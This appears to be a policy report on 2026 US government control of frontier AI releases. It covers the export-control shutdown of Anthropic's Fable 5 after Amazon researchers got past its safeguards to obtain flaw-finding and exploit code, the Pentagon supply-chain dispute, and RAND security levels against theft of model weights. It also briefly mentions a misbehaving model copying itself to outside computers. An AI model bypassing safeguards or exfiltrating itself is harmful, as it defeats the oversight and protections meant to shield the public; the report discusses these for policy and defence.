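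Critics answer that companies know what could happen if they refuse. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that no single step creates a licensing regime but that together the steps amount to one. The think tank is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI said it accepted the limits because that was the quickest way to a broad launch. Both explanations can be true, since a company that fears a ban has good reason to see cooperation as the quickest way to market.

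The criticism comes from the right as well as the left. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result an involuntary licensing regime. Its main practical complaint was that nobody knew the requirements, and that even the administration seemed unsure what would make it comfortable with a broad release. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, said the government had ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" because it had not prepared or hired the experts it needed.

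The critics' best evidence is the government's own records. Officials who send developers the names of partners "cleared" for early access are deciding part of the scope of a release. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that customers needed government clearance first, and the list of withheld messages supports this. OpenAI said it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which made the process sound more like a notification.

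For the leading closed models, then, the system works much like licensing whenever officials decide to intervene, but it lacks several protections that make an ordinary licence tolerable for the applicant. OpenAI had to negotiate with two cabinet secretaries, whereas someone who applies for a building permit can usually read the requirements, expect an answer by a certain date, ask for the reasons for a refusal and appeal.

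Unwritten rules also make favouritism easier. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one political party early access to a new model before an election, or who holds back one company's model while its competitor's goes on sale. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would have trouble detecting such favouritism because of the secrecy.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objected for a different reason. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote after Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, arguing that other countries would not follow American rules. A two-week delay alone seems unlikely to decide the race. The objection becomes stronger if reviews grow longer or developers start holding back models because they can't predict a review's outcome.

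### The legal arguments

Protect Democracy argues that the administration set up its review without legislation or any other legal authority (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The order cites no statute on AI. Just Security expected courts to quickly block a compulsory permit system with no plausible statutory basis. But a challenge is harder when a developer agrees to a request, because a court then has little to block. A company that might sue also has to deal with the same officials on its next model.

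The Center for American Progress sees a "stark contradiction" between the order's promise of no mandatory licensing and the action against Anthropic ten days later. The criticism is fair politically but weaker legally, because the no-licensing clause limits only section 3 and the Commerce Department acted under its export control powers. The order's wording doesn't settle whether those powers cover a model's public release.

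A company could also argue that release controls violate the First Amendment. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, quotes Dean W. Ball, an AI policy writer who wants lawyers to look for cases showing that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. US courts are especially suspicious of government orders that stop publication in advance, so a developer that won this argument would be in a strong position. Ball concedes that it won't be easy, given the national security stakes. A judge might well treat a chatbot's political essay as speech, but not a working attack it devised against a power station.

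### The case for a statute

Some critics of the current system think the government should be able to delay a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. It wants Congress to give the executive branch a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose any use of this power, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. These conditions would apply whichever law the government relied on, so officials could not avoid them by turning to export controls.

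Requiring officials to give reasons for a delay and meet a deadline seems better than either the present system or a ban on government intervention. If a model can break into hospital systems that nobody has repaired yet, a few weeks' delay may prevent a lot of harm, and competing developers have a financial reason to release too soon. But an official who faces neither requirement has little incentive to end a delay promptly. With a time limit, the government would have to show why a model should stay restricted.

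Despite its complaint about GPT-5.6, OpenAI planned to press for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems, Just Security reported in June, citing Politico. One of its executives said that no lab should make such decisions unilaterally. A company can reasonably support a compulsory test that also applies to all its competitors while objecting to a process in which officials approve its customers one by one. Large developers could also afford a compulsory test more easily than small developers could.

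Congress has several proposals to work from. The Center for American Progress describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of these issues. A draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would add transparency rules, independent audits and security testing. Another bill would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep their hacking tests secret but publish simple criteria, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

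Lawmakers would also have to decide what to do about open-weight models, which the current framework reportedly leaves out. The Center for American Progress wants the same disclosure and court review to apply if the government restricts an open-weight model.

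## The pressure behind voluntary cooperation

EO 14409 doesn't let officials force a developer to submit a model or delay a launch, but other laws let them hurt the business of a developer that refuses. Any developer that now agrees to a voluntary review knows that the US government used such laws against Anthropic twice in 2026. In March the Pentagon barred the company from its contracts after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. In June a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer.

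### What officials can compel

Export controls restrict which technology may reach foreigners. The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it sends a controlled product abroad. Letting a foreign citizen use the product inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for businesses, describes the June order as the first known use of these powers on a particular frontier model. The guide warns that the rules can reach people who never log in to the model. Suppose a bank in New York has connected its internal software to Claude, and an engineer who uses that software is an Indian citizen. If the software automatically sends the engineer's requests to a controlled model, the bank may need a licence.

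An export control can stop a developer from serving foreigners. It doesn't formally require the developer to change the model, hand it to the government or stop serving Americans, but a developer that can't tell which of its users are American has to stop serving everyone.

The government can also label a company a supply chain risk, which allows it to stop buying from the company and to bar government contractors from doing so. Two laws allow this. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 could exclude a supplier from all federal contracts, while 10 U.S.C. § 3252 covers only the Pentagon's. Congress wrote the second law out of concern that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The law defines supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Before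 using it, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

A supply chain label can't force a company to change its product, and private customers can still buy it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that § 3252 doesn't let the secretary exclude a company from other agencies' work or order every defence contractor to stop dealing with it.

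As a customer, the government can insist on its own terms and go elsewhere if a supplier refuses them, without needing any special power. Even the California court, which ruled against the Pentagon on almost everything else, accepted that the department may choose any AI vendor it likes. Anthropic could lose only its government business this way, including a July 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

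In February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might also use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the company's restrictions. The act lets the government direct private companies to supply what national defence requires. Export controls and procurement bans only stop a developer from doing something, whereas this law would have forced Anthropic to provide a service. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so nobody knows whether the law allows this.

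### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on these safeguards. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that got only slightly past them would be unlikely to reach anything dangerous. The US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total and found no universal jailbreak.

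Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. Amazon would not discuss the details, but a spokesperson said governments often ask the company about potential security risks.

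Officials called Anthropic on Friday, June 12. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cited a source close to the company who said the first call gave no details and only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a Commerce Department letter that barred any foreign national from using either model, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described the order as unprecedented.

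The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, it shut off both models for all customers that day. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days. Anthropic's other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

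Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific reason and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. It argued that if the government recalled a model for every narrow jailbreak, no frontier developer could release anything new. The company did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

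Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and the two sides met online every day. On June 26, two weeks after the order, the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counted more than 100 companies and federal agencies. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which suggests officials cared at least as much about who had the model as about what it would do when asked.

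Fortune (2026) reported at the time that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls altogether on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers got Fable 5 back on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

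### What Anthropic promised

When the controls ended, Anthropic announced four commitments to the government:

- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies expanded access to the model and its safeguards before broad release. Its technical staff will work alongside the testers.
- It will quickly investigate serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse and notify officials, let them test the safeguards it builds in response, show them its threat reports before publication, and join the clearinghouse for software flaws.
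- It will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.
- It will work with the government and other companies toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation, and contribute tests and tools.

Anthropic said the list mixed existing work with new proposals. It had signed its first testing agreement with the US institute almost two years earlier. The dedicated teams and the computing power look like the main additions, but Anthropic did not put a figure on either. It also began work with other companies on the jailbreak severity scale, so that both sides could use the same scores in a future dispute.

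None of the four commitments carries a penalty, and Anthropic made them in a blog post rather than a contract. But MeriTalk reported that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more. Anthropic is unlikely to treat the commitments as optional when it has just lost its best product for 19 days.

### Was the jailbreak serious?

The government never published its reasons, so the case for the order comes mostly from unnamed officials. One told Fox Business that Anthropic had shown "recklessness", referring more to its response to the problem than to the launch. In this account, the company brushed off the first warnings and claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.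 Several sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for EO 14409, which Trump had signed a week before the launch. If so, officials may have expected a company to pull a model when they asked, although they had not yet written the rules for the review.

The two sides also disagree about what Amazon found. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. Anthropic said the technique revealed nothing unique to Mythos and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration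 attack.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves. It is weaker evidence that the technique is harmless, because a trick that gets Fable 5 to find easy flaws might also get it to find difficult ones that only Fable 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique didn't do that, but outsiders have not seen the report. The company also made the finding sound milder at first. On June 12 it mentioned only minor, previously known flaws, and it did not disclose the demonstration attack until June 30.

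Anthropic's best support is the reported view of the government's own testers. Anthropic says that CAISI, as the Commerce Department's testing centre was then called, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The old safeguards were in place when the department issued its order. This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, but inventing it would have been risky while the company was negotiating with CAISI's parent department.

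Officials also gave other reasons, which don't fit together well. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, citing Axios, quoted one official as saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. A better classifier would do little to address that concern if officials expected someone to get past it anyway. A rule about foreigners is also an odd response to a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. Transformer argued that the administration wanted the model off the market for everyone and used export controls as the nearest available tool, knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down.

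On the public evidence, the jailbreak was probably narrow, and a recall was out of proportion to it. Officials could still reasonably have worried on June 12, when they had a report of a bypass in a model that Anthropic itself called better at hacking than all but the most skilled humans, and little time to check it. A pause of a few days, with written reasons, would have been easier to defend. Transformer wrote that the existing feud between the administration and Anthropic made it hard to tell whether safety was the motive.

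### The Pentagon dispute

The feud between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over contract terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine rather than a person decides to kill. In autumn 2025, while discussing a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. According to the California court's record, the company believed that Claude could not yet be trusted with lethal decisions and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

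The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say over military operations. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree, or he would label it a supply chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act. The court later noted that he had threatened to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

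At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with the company. Anthropic received the Pentagon's formal letter on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had called the company an unacceptable threat in a memo, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft of a contract.

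Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because the Pentagon had used both supply chain laws. The courts reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not meet the definition in § 3252. The Pentagon's whole justification for the designation was a four-page memo, and it had since conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, based largely on the company's statements to the press.

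The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case under the 2018 act. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Judge Gregory Katsas was more concerned about the future, since in three months the Pentagon would need a totally different model from the one it was using.

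The court voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the designation. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Henderson dissented, arguing that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" does not make a supplier a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

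Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon had made this point three weeks earlier, telling the appeals court that these were "distinct agency actions" (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). When the courts first split in April, MeriTalk reported that Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work. The September ruling seems to have changed little, since ABC News reported that the California decision was still in effect.

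On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

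Henderson seems to have the stronger argument about sabotage, which works because the victim doesn't expect it. A supplier that announces its limits in advance lets the Pentagon buy something else. Katsas's concern is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and perhaps to keep Claude out of weapons systems that its contractors build. But it can't justify Hegseth's attempt to stop a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its accounts.

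### Accepting more, or sharing less

Developers have cooperated more since June. Anthropic, which had refused a request to withdraw Fable 5, later promised earlier access, staff and computing power. Two weeks after the Commerce order, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. In September both companies released new models without British testing after the White House asked them to let American agencies go first. Each had other reasons to cooperate, so pressure doesn't fully explain the change, but no developer is known to have refused such a request since Anthropic did.

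Pressure worked less well in the dispute over the Pentagon contract. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, lost the business and went to court. The outcomes probably differed because of what the government asked for and what it could take away. In June, Anthropic could not sell its best model to anyone until it satisfied officials, which it could do with a new classifier and some promises. In February, officials wanted the company to give up limits it considered part of its reason for existing, and the contract was small for a company that investors would value at $965 billion in May. The wider ban was a greater threat. Anthropic told the court that the ban could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

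OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's safety measures as "safety theater", although OpenAI says they go further than Anthropic's did. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing how the safeguards work on classified networks. Either way, the deal gave the Pentagon a replacement supplier, and by mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). A developer has little bargaining power when it holds out for a condition that its rivals will waive or negotiate more quietly.

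Some in the industry resisted the pressure, though. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Several technology trade groups and a group of retired senior military officers also filed in support. After the court's April decision, one industry representative told the Associated Press that the Pentagon's actions were creating "substantial business uncertainty".

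Anthropic described that uncertainty to investors as it prepared to go public. It said it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the February ban and the Pentagon's designation, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters story in Business Standard. The company also described the June shutdown and warned that similar actions could happen again. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reported that Anthropic also warned that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts, however the litigation ends.

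These warnings are more useful as evidence of how the pressure works than of how likely another shutdown is, because companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A hospital that builds its records system on Claude has to consider whether the government might switch Claude off, and it may choose a developer that gets on better with officials. Anthropic can then lose sales even if the government takes no further action. Bove made a similar point about investors in July, when open hostility with the administration threatened to hinder the share sale.

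A company under this kind of pressure has reason to want its rivals to follow the same rules. In June, Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as showing that the company will host outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but will adopt its other ideas for controlling the pace of AI development only if the whole industry does.

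It is much harder to tell whether companies now share less, because they don't announce what they withhold. They do have an incentive to share less. Amazon's researchers did what good testers should, and within days their report had led to an important business partner losing its newest product. The next partner to find a bypass might tell only the developer, and developers might require this by contract. Companies may also become more careful about what they put in writing for officials.

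So far, at least in public, Anthropic has invited outsiders to report jailbreaks, and it said it would monitor the main channels for such reports around the clock. That is a sensible response to the events of June, since a developer that hears of a jailbreak first can fix it before officials call. But it depends on officials treating a promptly reported flaw as a sign of good security. The government has not said how serious a jailbreak must be before it will order another recall, so companies have to guess at that threshold when deciding whether to report one.

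The dispute may have had a clearer effect on what companies say publicly. The California court found that the government's actions had chilled speech, and the Pentagon counted Anthropic's dealings with the press as part of the risk in its memo. A developer that disagrees with an agency about safeguards now has good reason to keep the disagreement private, which leaves outsiders with less evidence about whether either side is right.

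## Protecting model weights from theft by states

Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026 because customers reached the model only through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. If a foreign intelligence service had copied the weights beforehand, that copy would have kept working, whatever the Commerce Department ordered.

Theft defeats all the misuse safeguards, since the thief can run the model without the developer's checks and train away its refusals. It can also defeat the purpose of a staged release, because the thief may get the model before the hospitals and utilities that officials wanted to have it first. A stolen model is also far cheaper to run than a new one is to train. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, and put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand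 tokens.

### How weights get out

RAND counted 38 ways an attacker could get at model weights, and thieves or spies have already used most of them against other targets. They fall into a few broad classes. An outsider can break in over the network, through a software flaw or an employee's login. An insider can copy the weights, perhaps after a bribe or a threat, and some spies apply for a job to become insiders. A supplier can deliver software or equipment that someone has tampered with. An attacker can enter the building or plant a device there.

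Strong security in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A developer that guards its main data centre perfectly can still lose the weights from a forgotten copy on an ordinary server. According to RAND, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

Model weights are large, so limiting the bandwidth out of the secure area can make them slow to steal. If the weights take up two terabytes and the only connection out carries 100 kilobytes a second, a thief using the whole connection would need about 231 days to copy them. The same connection could carry roughly 17,000 English words a second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a public service with millions of users. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others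 thought they would fail to stop thieves and badly hamper legitimate work.

Research methods are harder to protect than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal a valuable technique. A state that learns a developer's methods still has to train its own model, which takes a great deal of computing power, so losing methods is usually less immediately dangerous than losing weights.

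### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale describes how strong an attacker a developer can withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights only on guarded servers, encrypted transfers, outside security reviews |
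| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people, a programme against insider threats |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | Hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that protect the weights during use, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, hardware only from extremely reliable sources |

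The same intelligence service can be an SL4 or an SL5 attacker, depending on how much it wants the model. Leading services can mount more than 100 SL4 operations a year. For SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an effort comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, using techniques years ahead of public knowledge. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from frontier developers and specialists from government.

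Because a state attacker will get through some defences, RAND calls for independent layers of them, with two at security level 3 (SL3), four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

RAND's security levels (SL1 to SL5) are a guide, and nobody certifies companies against them. RAND based them largely on interviews with about 30 experts, who mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. A few thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A developer that meets the SL5 criteria therefore won't know whether it can keep out such a state.

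### Where developers stand in 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with security reviews of the companies, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarised the same report as placing both companies below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, said neither was "even fully" at SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

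Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, because developers keep many of their defences secret and an outsider may miss them. But Anthropic's own risk report from August 2026 described a similar gap. The company wrote that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it had released more than a year earlier, or more capable. Sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, were "out of scope" for its safeguards. It added that no frontier developer met that standard and that it was investing heavily to do so.

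Other estimates are close to this. Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force guessed in the talk *Security* that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met SL3. The companies seem to have made some progress in two years, but their models have also become far more valuable to steal.

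Public promises are a weaker guide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria, covering security against theft among other things. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. These scores measure written commitments, so a developer with strong security but a vague policy would score badly. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but a violation is hard to prove if the company promised only to act "as appropriate".

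Some of the plans also set low targets. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 study, noted that version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 doesn't cover insiders at all. Nevo also found that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

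### What a company can't do alone

A developer can buy most of what it needs for SL3. Beyond that, it needs things only a state has, beginning with knowledge of who plans to attack. A company can see attempts to break into its own network, but an intelligence service may know that a foreign agency plans to get in through a particular employee. Nevo proposes that American intelligence agencies collect information on threats to AI systems and send developers regular and emergency reports.

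The government has begun some of this, with early briefings for developers and the president's June 2026 memorandum on securing data centres and advanced AI. Companies are also acquiring the skills themselves. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. Former officers know how spies work, but they lose access to current intelligence when they leave the agency.

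Companies are similarly limited in the background checks they can run. They can interview a candidate's references but can't search intelligence files, and employment law restricts what they may ask. The SL5 Task Force has designed a five-tier private scheme in which people with more access undergo deeper checks and closer monitoring. The draft standard describes this as the closest a company can feasibly get to government vetting, but leaves open whether it is enough. Nevo wants CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for clearances, to develop screening for AI staff. That might require changes to the law, for which there is a precedent in the nuclear industry.

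CAISI and UK AISI already test developers' models, but mainly by attacking the safeguards. Testing the protection of weights means trying to steal them. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises led by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA, with secret software flaws, physical break-ins, deception and the login of an employee assumed to have gone rogue. No agency appears to have announced such an exercise with a frontier developer. One obstacle may be that using a secret flaw in a test risks revealing it to the company, which would then want to fix it.

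Trusted hardware also depends on chipmakers. At SL5, the weights should stay encrypted until they are inside the AI chip, so that someone who controls the rest of the computer can't read them. According to the draft standard, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs aren't meant to withstand an attacker who has physical possession of the chip. Nevo suggests that the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pay for better designs. The Commerce Department could trace where components come from, and agencies could release anti-tampering technology they have so far withheld.

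Private guards cannot stop a determined state, so Nevo wants the Defense or Energy Department to build small secure sites for running finished models, and then full-sized data centres. The government would own these and companies would help operate them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for securing AI infrastructure, as Banerjee and Aarne note, but no full SL5 site appears to be under construction.

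Experts broadly support a larger government role. More than 20 leaders and specialists ranked possible projects for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). They put a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage first in importance, and joint public and private investment in security sixth. Deterrence is entirely a job for governments, since a company can't impose sanctions on a country that steals from it. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to developers and governments and could profit from some of the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check the work with that conflict in mind.

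### What high security costs

The higher security levels cost money and change how people work. RAND warned that SL4 requires developers to give up far more productivity and convenience than the levels below it.

The draft SL5 standard would slow research. It keeps the weights in enclaves, closed-off parts of an isolated network where only code that staff have tested and signed can run. A researcher who can now change a line of code and restart an experiment within minutes would have to wait for approval. If each check took two hours, four changes would take a working day. Outside data would wait in quarantine until software and people had screened it. The draft allows AI models to run experiments outside the enclaves, which would recover some of the lost speed.

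The developer also has to run more systems: the enclaves, a wider research network with no internet connection, and a separate system for customers, who can't reach a model on an isolated network. Links between secure sites need two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, in case one has a hidden weakness. RAND accepted that weights in commercial use can't be fully isolated and called for new hardware to protect them.

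Protecting the weights means fewer people can work directly with the model. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could never be secure unless a company cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A restricted interface eases the problem by letting researchers use the weights without being able to copy them. The SL5 draft also requires that nobody work alone in the most sensitive areas, so a one-hour repair there takes two hours of staff time, and both people need the highest level of vetting.

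Staff in the top security tiers would have to accept interviews with their acquaintances, intensive monitoring at work and restrictions on what they do after leaving. These requirements make hiring harder, because some good candidates would refuse them and could join a rival with looser rules.

For buildings, the draft borrows from the rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence, including controlled entrances and shielding to stop equipment from leaking readable signals. A developer can't easily add these to a finished data centre. It may also have to give up training one model across several distant sites. Such training can require the sites to exchange updates about as large as the model itself, so a connection slow enough to prevent theft would also be too slow for training. For one type of training, the task force tentatively suggests carrying encrypted drives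 between sites once a day, though it lists this among its unsolved problems.

Published estimates of the total are scarce. Nevo writes that full-scale SL5 data centres would need "tens of billions in funding", without giving their number, their size or any calculation. The figure seems to include chips and power that developers would buy anyway, and so to overstate the extra cost of security. If security accounted for a tenth of a $30 billion site, it would cost $3 billion, but the tenth is only an assumption, and nobody has published a better figure. The estimate also leaves out lost research time, which could matter more than the money to a company in a close race.

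There is more agreement about time. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. This assumes they start immediately on the slowest work, such as constructing buildings and designing chips. Even six months is long by the industry's standards. Until SL5 was in place, a developer that discovered a dangerous ability in a newly trained model would have to keep the weights under weaker protection, stop using them, or move them elsewhere. Nevo's small government sites could hold the weights in such an emergency.

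The draft is easier to follow when the developer doesn't sell access to the model. It is mainly intended for companies close to automating AI research, whose best models may be worth more to them for internal use than as products. OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The defences would also make it harder for a misbehaving model to copy itself to outside computers, which the draft treats as a form of insider risk.

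### What other dangerous industries did

Nevo argues that developers underinvest in security because a company bears only part of the harm if someone steals its model, and because it falls behind if it pays for protection while its rivals don't. Other industries have had the same problem. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, compares security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records, electricity, payment cards and government contractors. It also draws on earlier research and interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

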